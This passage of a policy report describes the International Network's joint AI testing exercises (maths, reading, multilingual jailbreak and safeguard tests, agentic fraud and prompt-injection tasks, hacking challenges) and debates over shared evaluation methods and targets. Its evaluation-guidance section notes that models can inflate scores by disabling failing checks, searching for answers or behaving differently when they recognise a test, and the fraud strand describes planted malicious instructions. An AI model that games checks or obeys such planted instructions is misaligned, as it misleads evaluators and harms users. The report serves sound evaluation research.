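On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 89.9%, against 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for the UK. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the software that extracted the final answer and to limits on how much the model could write. A correct solution gets no credit if the model reaches the limit before giving its answer. After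 corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. Here the institutes wrote their prompts differently on purpose. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall.

| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |
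| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | None | Basic | 73.3 |

The British and American institutes tested the same model, but an official who saw only their scores might think they had tested different ones. The GSM8K gap came from a technical problem that the institutes could fix, but the SQuAD2.0 gap arose because the American team chose to work harder to get the model's best performance. The institutes found it helpful to report how the score varied across prompts.

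Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were in English even when the question was in another language, and the institutes thought examples in each language might have helped.

The members admitted that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to distinguish the best models. That didn't matter much for a rehearsal, but it leaves open whether three institutes would agree as closely on a hard test.

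### The same prompts in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. Its main strand tested whether models' safeguards hold in different languages, and a smaller one covered cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the language tests.

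The institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and called them A and B without revealing which was which. The full English set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks, 148 about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though for some languages they translated only part of the set. Singapore ran the tests in every language. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People who knew the language then rated the answer, and their rating decided the score.

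On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Other languages tended to lag slightly behind English, but none by more than about 10 to 15%. The averages hide some large differences:

- In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably.
- On privacy, English did worse than other languages. It was about 8% behind the best of them for Model A and 14% behind for Model B.
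- In Kiswahili, the two models were up to 31 percentage points apart, depending on the type of harm.

Some answers passed in English but failed in another language, or the reverse. Vij and colleagues found that over 80% of these mismatches came from real differences in what the models wrote, rather than from raters applying different standards. Some of those differences may still be due to the translation of the prompt.

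The judge model was less reliable. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including Kiswahili, it disagreed on 5% or fewer. If all its errors in Japanese were in the same direction, an institute that relied on the judge could report a result almost 19 percentage points away from one that relied on people.

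The judge most often missed harmful content when it followed a warning. One prompt gave a man's name and address and asked about running a DNA test on a lock of his hair. The model explained what the test would require and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this because of the warning, but the human rater thought the answer encouraged the user to go ahead.

Culture caused problems that better translation wouldn't fix. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models often avoided a blunt refusal, which would seem impolite. A scorer looking for the equivalent of "I can't help with that" could miss the indirect refusals. The Canadian team translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts described misuse in one place but not in the other.

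### Agents, fraud and leaked information

The same nine members, without the United States, took part in the third exercise, which they published in July 2025. The exercise covered AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports its two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

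Singapore led the fraud and leakage strand. It gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Some tasks asked for something criminal. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing a planted malicious instruction, or were vague enough that a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person. To pass, the agent had to refuse the criminal tasks and either complete the harmless ones safely or ask for clarification where needed.

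Model A, a large closed model, passed between about 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, with an average of 46%. Model B, a smaller open one, passed between 14% and 35%, with an average of 23%. Model A did better than Model B in every language. Model A's own pass rate was highest in English, but Model B passed 24% of tasks in English and 35% in French. A French official who relied on the English results would have ranked the two models correctly but misjudged how safe each one was.

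The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. Agents failed about 30% of harmless tasks in English because they couldn't complete them. Incompetence can also make a model seem safer. Model B protected sensitive information better in Farsi than in English, by 8 percentage points. The Canadian team, which analysed the Farsi results, thought this was because the model was worse at following planted instructions in Farsi. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

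Two judge models did worse than the single judge in the earlier exercise. One disagreed with human raters on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually more lenient than the raters, but stricter in Mandarin. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had been among the earlier judge's better languages a few months before, so an institute can't assume that a judge it has checked on conversations will also work on agents.

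The institutes had to translate the agents' tools as well as the tasks, and inconsistent translations sometimes made a tool fail. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in five languages used in Southeast Asia, translates the conversation, the tools and the background information one at a time so that researchers can tell which one caused a failure.

### Which settings changed the hacking scores

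In the hacking strand, the British, Australian and EU institutes ran two open models, E and F, on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 that turned out to be much easier. The models attempted each task ten times. Each institute then changed different settings to see which ones affected the results. In the table, temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is, and tokens are the pieces of text a model processes.

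| What differed | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Model E solved 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench; Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2% |
| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%; Model F changed little |
| Wording of the prompt | Scores fell by up to 6 points, but the overall effect was not significant |
| Removal of a tool | Scores fell slightly, but the overall effect was not significant |
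| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost none |

The report's list of key findings names Model F as the one that got worse at high temperatures, but the detailed results show that it was Model E.

The European Commission's announcement of the exercise, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), stressed that small changes in design can greatly affect results. The hacking results support this only in part. Agents that lost a tool usually found a workaround, such as running Python from the command line. Temperature mattered for only one of the two models, and in the fraud strand South Korea found that it made no significant difference to Model A. Evaluators apparently can't tell in advance which settings will matter. Seah and colleagues recommend trying a few settings on a handful of tasks before each full evaluation.

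Faults in the test environment may have mattered more than the prompts. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. In one task the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. A better model might have worked around many of these faults, so they don't explain every failure. But an institute that repaired the environment would probably get higher scores than one that didn't, even if both used the same questions and prompts.

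### How much could be chance

Scores also vary by chance. In an example from Canada's institute, a model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, roughly the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions (ISED).

The simplest formula for the margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n the number of questions. With p = 0.83 and n = 100, the margin is 7.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 76% to 90%. The Canadian institute doesn't name its formula, but its figures match Wilson's, which is more reliable for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%:

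(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, this becomes (0.849 ± 0.076)/1.038, or 74% to 89%.

Now suppose a rival model scores 87. Its own interval is 79% to 92%, which overlaps with the first. Overlap alone doesn't settle the matter, so it is better to calculate the margin for the difference:

1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.87 × 0.13/100) = 9.9 percentage points

The rival therefore leads by 4 points, give or take 10, so it could be anywhere from 6 points worse to 14 points better. Each model would have to answer about 600 questions to reduce the margin of error to 4 points.

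This formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. If both models answered the same 100 questions, the evaluator could look only at the questions on which they differed. The evidence for the rival would be strongest if it got right every question the first model did, plus four more. But if the models were equally good, all four questions would still favour the same model one time in eight.

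In the Network's fraud strand, Model A passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. By the same calculation, the margin of error for that difference is about 11 points, so the 10-point gap could be chance, although comparing results task by task might narrow the margin. Model A led Model B by 33 points in English, far more than chance would explain. The 24-point gap between Model A's best and worst languages is also probably too large to be chance.

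Models can also give different answers when they repeat the same task. On Intercode, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the 79 tasks, and Model E did so in 39. But the main results of both language exercises come from one run per model and language. In the hacking strand, repeating tasks reduced uncertainty over the first five attempts, after which it levelled off. Even ten attempts at Cybench cover only the same 40 tasks, and a different 40 might have been easier.

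The exercises don't show how much of the differences came from each cause, but their designs help separate them. On SQuAD2.0, the institutes tested the same model in the same language, with uncertainty below half a point, so the prompts must explain nearly all of the 9-point gap. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore kept the settings the same and the largest gaps were too big to be chance, which leaves language, culture and translation as possible causes. The causes are hardest to separate in the fraud results, because language, faulty tools and small samples all affected the scores.

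### What this means for shared and local tests

The pilot is the best evidence for a common set. Three institutes began with different scores for the same capability, found the cause within weeks, and ended less than 2 points apart. They could do this only because they had chosen the same target and the same questions. The hacking results also support a common set. If one institute had measured Model E's "hacking skill" with Intercode and another with Cybench, their scores would have differed by 57 points, whereas different prompts changed the scores by 6 points at most. Common questions therefore seem to matter more than identical prompts, at least for these models. The Network later drew up rules for comparable scoring, which can help institutes run a test in the same way but can't make two different tests equivalent.

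The results on safeguards are better evidence for local testing. A government whose citizens speak Telugu can't infer from an English score how a model will respond to them, or trust an automated judge that nobody has checked in Telugu. It may also have to test the whole product, since filters can change the outcome. In Farsi, a small filter model flagged as harmful every fraud prompt and 96.5% of prompts about sensitive information. But many of those prompts were ordinary requests, so the filter might also have blocked legitimate work.

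Countries can sometimes adapt a test to local conditions without changing what it measures. Kenya's fraud tasks referred to M-Pesa, a mobile payment service. For the Hindi version, Singapore's translators replaced it with Airtel Money, which is more familiar to Hindi speakers, but the type of fraud stayed the same. Institutes could agree on what to measure and let each country adapt the details, although every adaptation makes the scores a little harder to compare.

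The exercises are weak evidence for either side because each language test covered only two models. In the fraud strand, Model A was larger than Model B, so its first place in every language isn't surprising. Two models of similar quality might well rank differently from one language to another. Singapore also ran most of the language tests in the later exercises, which kept the settings consistent but provides less evidence about whether institutes working separately would agree.

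The language tests also mostly measured how models respond to harmful requests, whereas a common set would cover what models can do. A model's refusals can vary between languages even if its knowledge of chemistry doesn't. The pilot did compare a capability across languages and found large gaps, but it involved one institute and one model, and its worked examples were in English. For hacking and weapons, the gaps may matter less, since an attacker can use whichever language works best. If so, a security agency could rely on a foreign test run in English more safely than a health ministry could.

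## Who would choose the common set, and who could test against it

Whoever wrote a common list of capabilities would influence institutes' spending and hiring. Two documents from November 2026 show how much the choice of author could matter. In Paris, six governments and ten AI companies signed a declaration that singles out cyber attacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference written mostly by researchers at Chinese institutions, gives more urgency to crime and other misuse, false information, and threats to critical systems. It also covers slower effects on employment and education.

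Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also want models that could do widespread, irreversible harm to be tested for dangerous capabilities before release, and they include loss of control among those dangers. But an institute with time for only one new test might choose to test for loss of control after reading the Paris text, and for the ability to write convincing fake news after reading theirs.

### Four possible authors

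Nobody has the job of writing the list. Few authors have weighed the candidates against one another, so this comparison is a reconstruction.

| Candidate | Members | Expertise | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Nine countries and the EU | Testing advanced models | None over developers, though the EU has its own legal powers |
| UN scientific panel | 40 researchers from different regions and disciplines | Assessing research from many fields | Can advise governments |
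| Standards bodies | Government and company experts, depending on the body | Turning existing knowledge into agreed rules | Standards are usually voluntary, but trade rules can give them force |
| Developers | The companies that build the models | Knowledge of their own models, including unreleased ones | Control over access, but no public mandate |

The Network's members have the most relevant experience because they test models themselves and have already done so together. The UN panel could represent more of the world. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes the original proposal for such a panel, which would report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. Such a report could establish that hacking deserves attention, but someone would still have to design tasks to test for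 it, and the panel would probably have to ask the institutes to do that.

Rivals can at least review evidence together. The United States and China took part in the 30-country scientific report on AI safety that Britain led in 2024. Bucknall and colleagues warn that political pressure could still distort this kind of work.

Standards bodies have the same problem. A World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones, so that they can't favour their own companies. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese organisations have pushed standards that suit them through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and the agreement then helps justify imposing those standards on foreign companies in China. They consider this an exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well. Standards also codify what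 people already know, so they suit a test of reading comprehension better than a test of whether a model could escape its operators' control, which experts are still working out how to design.

Developers know their models best, and many have published frameworks for managing the risks. In China, 17 companies signed a separate set of voluntary safety commitments. Bucknall and colleagues see a role for governments in setting the criteria for judging such frameworks. Otherwise a company could drop a capability from its list just as its models became good at it. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion shows how easily a company can change its own list, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI did so because its models were becoming more persuasive.

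In one sensible arrangement, a body with wide membership would choose the broad areas and the institutes would design the tests. The process would probably be slow, and every government would have to accept a list that left out some of its own priorities.

### National interests inside and outside the Network

In its statement of 13 February 2026, NIST promised that CAISI would use its place in the Network to advocate for American interests and for approaches to evaluation that reflect "gold-standard measurement science". NIST evidently expects the two aims to coincide, and on methods they may well. It said the members' consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and that CAISI had drawn on its close work with industry. If other governments adopt methods that American companies already know, those companies will have less to change. NIST doesn't make that argument, but it would be a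 good reason for an American agency to care about the Network.

Other governments also want the rules to suit them. In an interview mostly about protecting children from AI, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said he would champion European regulation and push the Americans, Canadians and others to follow it, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). Governments that bargain this way could still agree on a list where their interests coincide, as they do on hacking.

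States outside the Network have no part in the bargaining. They could inherit a list they didn't write, which is the concern behind Finlay's proposal to link the institutes with the UN. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI, using public information up to August 2026. Most were fairly well prepared in their institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. A country that can't design its own tests will probably adopt whatever list comes with free tools. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want evaluation tools and methods to be usable in more countries, which would help but wouldn't by itself give those countries a say in what the tests measure.

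As a member of the Network, Kenya wrote tasks about mobile-payment fraud for the third joint exercise. A country outside the Network has no equivalent way to add its own tasks. But a small state can still benefit from knowing which models are good at hacking, even if it didn't choose to test for that capability.

### Britain's access to American models

In September 2026 the director of UK AISI, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said only a set of American organisations could use it. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The White House and the two companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models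 from British testers*), but a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an unnamed senior American official said that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". But UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. American officials may have reviewed that model first, or they may have applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

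The British government played down the problem. De Zoete wrote that the institute could still test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps", and a government statement said it continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. The timing was awkward because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in New York that week, calling for a "single set of global principles and standards" and promoting UK AISI as a leader in the field. President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported.

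By 12 October the restriction seemed to be over. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and was working with the US government (The Indian Express). He didn't name every model, and the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so access to a Google model doesn't show that UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan was confident that it could test new models, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

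Other allies depend on the United States in the same way. At the G7 summit in June, Macron urged the United States to share its most advanced AI (WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI*, 2026).

### A list without a model to test

If the Network had agreed before September that every member would measure hacking with the same tasks, UK AISI could have prepared the tasks and trained its staff, but it would still have had no result for Mythos 5.1. The agreed tasks wouldn't have helped British officials decide whether to warn hospitals about that model.

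An institute without early access can wait for the public version, but that version has all its safeguards on and might refuse to attempt the same tasks. Its score would then reflect its safeguards as well as its skill. Two institutes could therefore use the same list and questions and still publish different scores for what looked like the same model. The later result would also come too late to influence the release.

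Every institute has access to models that anyone can download, and a common list would help it compare its results on them with other countries'. For closed models, an institute without access has to rely on somebody else's tests. A common list would make those results easier to interpret, but only if the institute that ran the tests published them. Administration officials have told CAISI to stop publishing such results.

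A common list might also help institutes get access to models, since a developer has less reason to refuse one standard request than ten different ones. It wouldn't have solved Britain's problem in September, because the reported obstacle was the US government. UK AISI is the best-funded government AI body in the world, according to Business Standard. If it can lose access to a model, smaller institutes can hardly count on getting it.

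### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, Macron convened about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers for a meeting that ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the call's contents, based on an account by the Élysée, the French president's office. The signatories promised to build on the Network's work by setting up a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of advanced models. Evaluations would focus particularly on malicious use and loss of control. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public directory.

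How much the directory contains will depend largely on who decides which results are sensitive. Governments have the most reason to keep results on hacking and weapons secret, so the directory could have the fewest results in the areas the signatories care about most. But UK AISI and CAISI published hacking scores for Kimi K3 in July, which suggests that they can publish at least some results on sensitive subjects.

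The first governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Of these, only Canada and France are members of the Network in their own right, although Finland and the Netherlands belong to the EU, which is also a member. The British and Japanese leaders and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but their governments weren't among the signatories. Nobody on the list of participants officially represented the EU (dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026)). Macron wrote that he had secured "commitments from everyone", as quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), but the signatures don't show that. The declaration remains open to others.

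Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral but not Google or Meta (BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The developers promised to help qualified independent experts evaluate their models. A company could presumably keep that promise by choosing American experts, and the US government hasn't promised to let it choose anyone else. The Élysée's communiqué gave no timetable and no penalties for breaking the commitments (Libnanews, 2026).

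Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, was more flexible. Libnanews reports that she called for closer exchanges between countries on assessing risk, but also said that states could monitor models in different ways. She may have been talking more about regulation than about which capabilities to measure. If so, her remark is compatible with a common list, since Japan could measure the same capabilities as France and still regulate AI differently.

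Burnham offered UK AISI's expertise and wanted to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so agreement there would mean more than it did in Paris but would also be harder to reach.

### What allies can share

Allies trust one another more than rivals do, but they still keep secrets. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggests that before the British and American institutes share information with the Network, they ask whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security, and whether the information includes a company's secrets. Under this proposal, they would share the information if both answers are clearly no. If either answer is yes, they would keep it from the Network, though they might share it with a trusted ally. They would decide uncertain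 cases one at a time.

| Thurnherr's advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, early research, forecasts of capabilities and risks, test results after a model's release |
| Keep back | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, developers' secrets, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

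A list of measurement targets would probably belong in the first row, next to evaluation standards. The scores mostly belong in the second row, partly because developers may cooperate less with an institute that shares too much about their models. Institutes could therefore agree on what to measure long before they agreed to share the results. Thurnherr also regards risk thresholds as a political choice that each country may rightly want to make for itself. She thinks countries can still agree on how likely an event is and what its consequences would be, because those are questions of evidence.

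The autumn dispute was about the last row. Thurnherr advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models, but she made an exception for trusted allies, which would cover Britain. She also assumed the British institute would have privileged access to information about advanced models, but warned that this might not last.

Thurnherr points out that sharing too much has drawbacks even when nothing leaks. If institutes avoid all duplication, nobody may check an important result, and a strategy that several institutes have adopted is harder to correct. A common list could have the same effect, because if it left out a danger, ten institutes might all overlook it.

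### What rivals can share

Rivals have to assume that the other side will use whatever it learns. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas in which rivals might cooperate on AI safety. They judged that agreeing on best practices and developing ways to verify each other's claims would be easier than sharing infrastructure or evaluations, but they don't think rivals should avoid the harder areas altogether.

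Evaluations are difficult partly because a good test can help to improve the model being tested. Evaluators found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers have since built that instruction into their reasoning models. A rival could similarly build a new technique for eliciting hacking ability into its own models. Anyone trying to develop a dangerous capability could also use a scoring system for it to measure their progress. To estimate how much damage AI hacking could do to a country's infrastructure, evaluators may need to know where that infrastructure is weak.

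Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as how often a model produces false or biased content. Such tests would reveal few military secrets, but rivals might not agree on the right answers. A Chinese institute is unlikely to accept CAISI's scoring of Chinese Communist Party narratives, for example. Testing models in many languages may be more promising, because every country has expertise that the others need.

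In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. A list of AI dangers might also be safe to share, although a working set of hacking tasks almost certainly wouldn't be.

### Whether targets have to be secret too

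Secrecy is a much bigger obstacle to common test items than to common targets. Governments have already publicly named hacking and biological weapons as targets, and knowing that Britain tests for these capabilities doesn't teach anyone how to make a weapon. Institutes can keep the questions secret, as NIST already does, and Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials of secure environments for doing this.

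But a broad target may not be enough to make results comparable, as CAISI's two kinds of "cyber" test showed. A more precise target would solve that problem, but outsiders could also learn more from it. If an institute announced that it was measuring attacks on the control software of one make of water pump, attackers would learn where officials thought the country was vulnerable.

Allies can handle this by publishing the broad target and exchanging the details privately. Rivals probably can't, but they might be able to check each other's honesty. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other would see. Similarly, an institute might report that an AI model had completed 17 of 32 steps in an attack, without describing the steps. Bucknall and colleagues propose joint research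 on verifiable audits, which would let others confirm a reported result. They warn that one side could cheat by hiding a backdoor in the verification system, and they suggest developing it in the open and paying people to find flaws. Even a perfect audit would confirm only the score, not whether the hidden questions were a good test.

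## How shared methods with national targets would work

Governments can agree on how to measure AI capabilities even if they disagree about which ones to measure. This compromise as a whole is a reconstruction, but the shared methods are more developed because the Network has written many of them down.

### From a purpose to a score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, its guidance of July 2026, covers existing tests that software scores automatically. That software is often another language model. An institute that followed the guidance to test a model's hacking skill would go through these steps:

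1. State the objective. Comparing several models is one objective and estimating the risk that criminals will misuse a model is another, and they may need different tests.
2. Define the target. The institute specifies what it means by hacking skill and what it leaves out, such as stealth. If the skill has parts, such as finding a flaw and exploiting it, the institute measures them separately where it can.
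3. Argue for validity. It explains why the tasks are relevant to real attacks, compares the test with similar ones and admits its weaknesses.
4. Choose a test. It surveys public benchmarks, reads some of the questions and checks whether each benchmark measures what its makers claim. If a benchmark is only related to the target, the institute needs evidence of the link, from experts or from a theory of how an attack would happen.
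5. Design the protocol. It settles the prompts, settings and scoring, and decides how much precision it can afford.
6. Elicit the capability. It tries different prompts and settings on practice questions, and records what it changed, why, and with what effect.
7. Run and debug the test. It starts with a small run, keeps full logs and reads transcripts, especially of failures.

Elicitation involves a trade-off between tuning the prompts well and measuring the final score precisely. An evaluator who tunes prompts on the same questions that count towards the result may get a misleadingly high score, so the Network wants practice and final questions kept apart. Its rule of thumb is to explore with two to five questions, tune on 70–80% of the benchmark and save 20–30% for the final score. A benchmark of 100 questions might then leave 25. At a score of 75%, the usual margin of error is about 17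 percentage points on 25 questions, compared with 8.5 on 100. Cybench, which has 40 hacking tasks, would leave about ten. The Network adds that the number of practice questions matters more than the percentage, so an institute with a large benchmark can save a larger share for the final score.

Debugging matters because a model can get a high score without having the skill. It may search for the answers online, disable a check that it's failing or find a solution that someone left in the test environment. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and they may recognise one without saying so. Sometimes the company that hosts the model causes the problem by running a compressed or wrongly configured copy. The Network therefore recommends comparing early results with the developer's own scores and investigating any large difference.

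### Same scoring, different prompts

The Network separates how evaluators score answers from how they obtain them. Evaluators comparing models should always use the same scoring criteria and the same grader. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their purpose. They should hold a prompt constant to learn whether it works better for one model than for another, but give each model the prompt that suits it if they want to find the best each can do.

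This rule gives the compromise much of its flexibility. A security agency can try to get the best performance out of a model while a health ministry tests it on ordinary settings, and both can use the same scorer. Their scores still won't be directly comparable. In the Network's first joint exercise, different prompts alone produced a 9-point gap on a reading test.

Scoring answers identically is also difficult. An automated judge can be more accurate in one language than in another, as the later joint exercises showed. The Network also lets evaluators revise their scoring guide after seeing some early answers, since a model may answer in a way nobody expected. If Canada's institute revised its guide and Japan's didn't, their scores would no longer be comparable. One remedy draws on the Network's advice on record-keeping. If institutes number each version of a test and keep the model's full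 answers, they can rescore the old answers under the new guide without running the model again.

Shared methods may also influence the choice of target. The Network warns that automation favours capabilities that a machine can score easily over those that evaluators care about. Software can check whether an attack got into a computer, but is much worse at checking whether advice to a farmer was wise. A government that adopted the shared tools might drift towards targets they can score easily, while believing it was still choosing freely.

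### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret results, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) also makes clear. So an institute can follow every step and still not know whether a score should worry anyone. The guidance also excludes:

- attempts to break through a model's safeguards;
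- tests of AI agents;
- tests that need an expert to judge professional work;
- tests of what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do;
- studies of how much a model helps people;
- open-world evaluations, which give AI systems long tasks in realistic, loosely controlled settings.

Agents are the most serious omission from the agreed methods. An AI system that moves through a company's network is an agent, so the hacking tests most informative to governments are largely outside those methods. The Network thinks many of its practices also apply to agents, but agents raise further questions, such as which tools to give them and how to isolate them from real systems. UK AISI says the Network's members will pay particular attention to agents in their next round of guidance.

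NIST AI 800-2, the American draft on which the Network built its guidance, has a wider scope. It covers agents as well as language models, and one of its three parts deals with analysing and reporting results. The other two, on choosing a test and running it, match the two main parts of the Network's guidance. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI, but also for people who read the results, such as procurement officials. The Network refers evaluators to the draft for detail at almost every step, and adds more advice on elicitation. Both documents are voluntary.

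NIST took comments on the draft until the end of March 2026. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers pointed NIST to their work on the reliability of agents. An average score can hide the fact that an agent succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Tidler, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) summarises a preprint's finding that models' performance had improved much more than their reliability. A government that wants to leave an agent to work alone should care about reliability at least as much as performance.

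### Agreement outside the Network

Researchers outside government are also working on common methods. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that gathers published test results and shows what is missing from each. Its cards differ from Jo and Wilson's similarly named card, which records the theory behind a test. Reuel and colleagues worked out what a report should contain by reviewing 52 papers and interviewing evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. The tool extracts most of the information automatically because people rarely fill in long forms.

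It also traces each score to its source. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to the model's accuracy on the advanced problems in MATH-500, a shorter version of the benchmark, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Comparing that figure with another model's score on the whole of MATH would mean comparing results from different tests.

The tool covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Reuel and colleagues found that:

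- 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test.
- Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of those settings and the developers supplied none.
- For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one organisation had reported a score.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% limit in 51.9% of cases.

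The results came from 30 organisations, and many were not produced by governments, so the institutes' own reports may be better. Still, the third finding suggests a problem with using shared methods for national targets, because a government that chooses its own targets will often be the only one measuring them.

Another project, Evals-consensus, seeks agreement through the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Tidler and colleagues report that it consults people from policy, universities, industry and evaluation practice. The organisers registered their procedure in advance, which makes it harder to change the rules to get a preferred result. The method is a sensible way to find out whether specialists agree on reporting rules, such as including a margin of error in every report.

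A government that reuses somebody else's result also has to trust the people who produced it. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, proposed a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independent work. The conditions cover access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and when evaluators should withdraw over a conflict of interest, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026).

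Support for such standards is growing. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September in favour of standards for independent evaluators, and that nearly 30 countries supported a statement calling for independent evaluation. California adopted a law setting standards for organisations that employ evaluators. State assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they test. An institute could follow AI 800-2 fully and still not persuade a foreign government if the developer had paid for the work.

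### What to share and what to keep

Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, distinguish four levels at which UK AISI and the EU AI Office could work together:

- Collaboration means that staff from both bodies try to solve a problem together.
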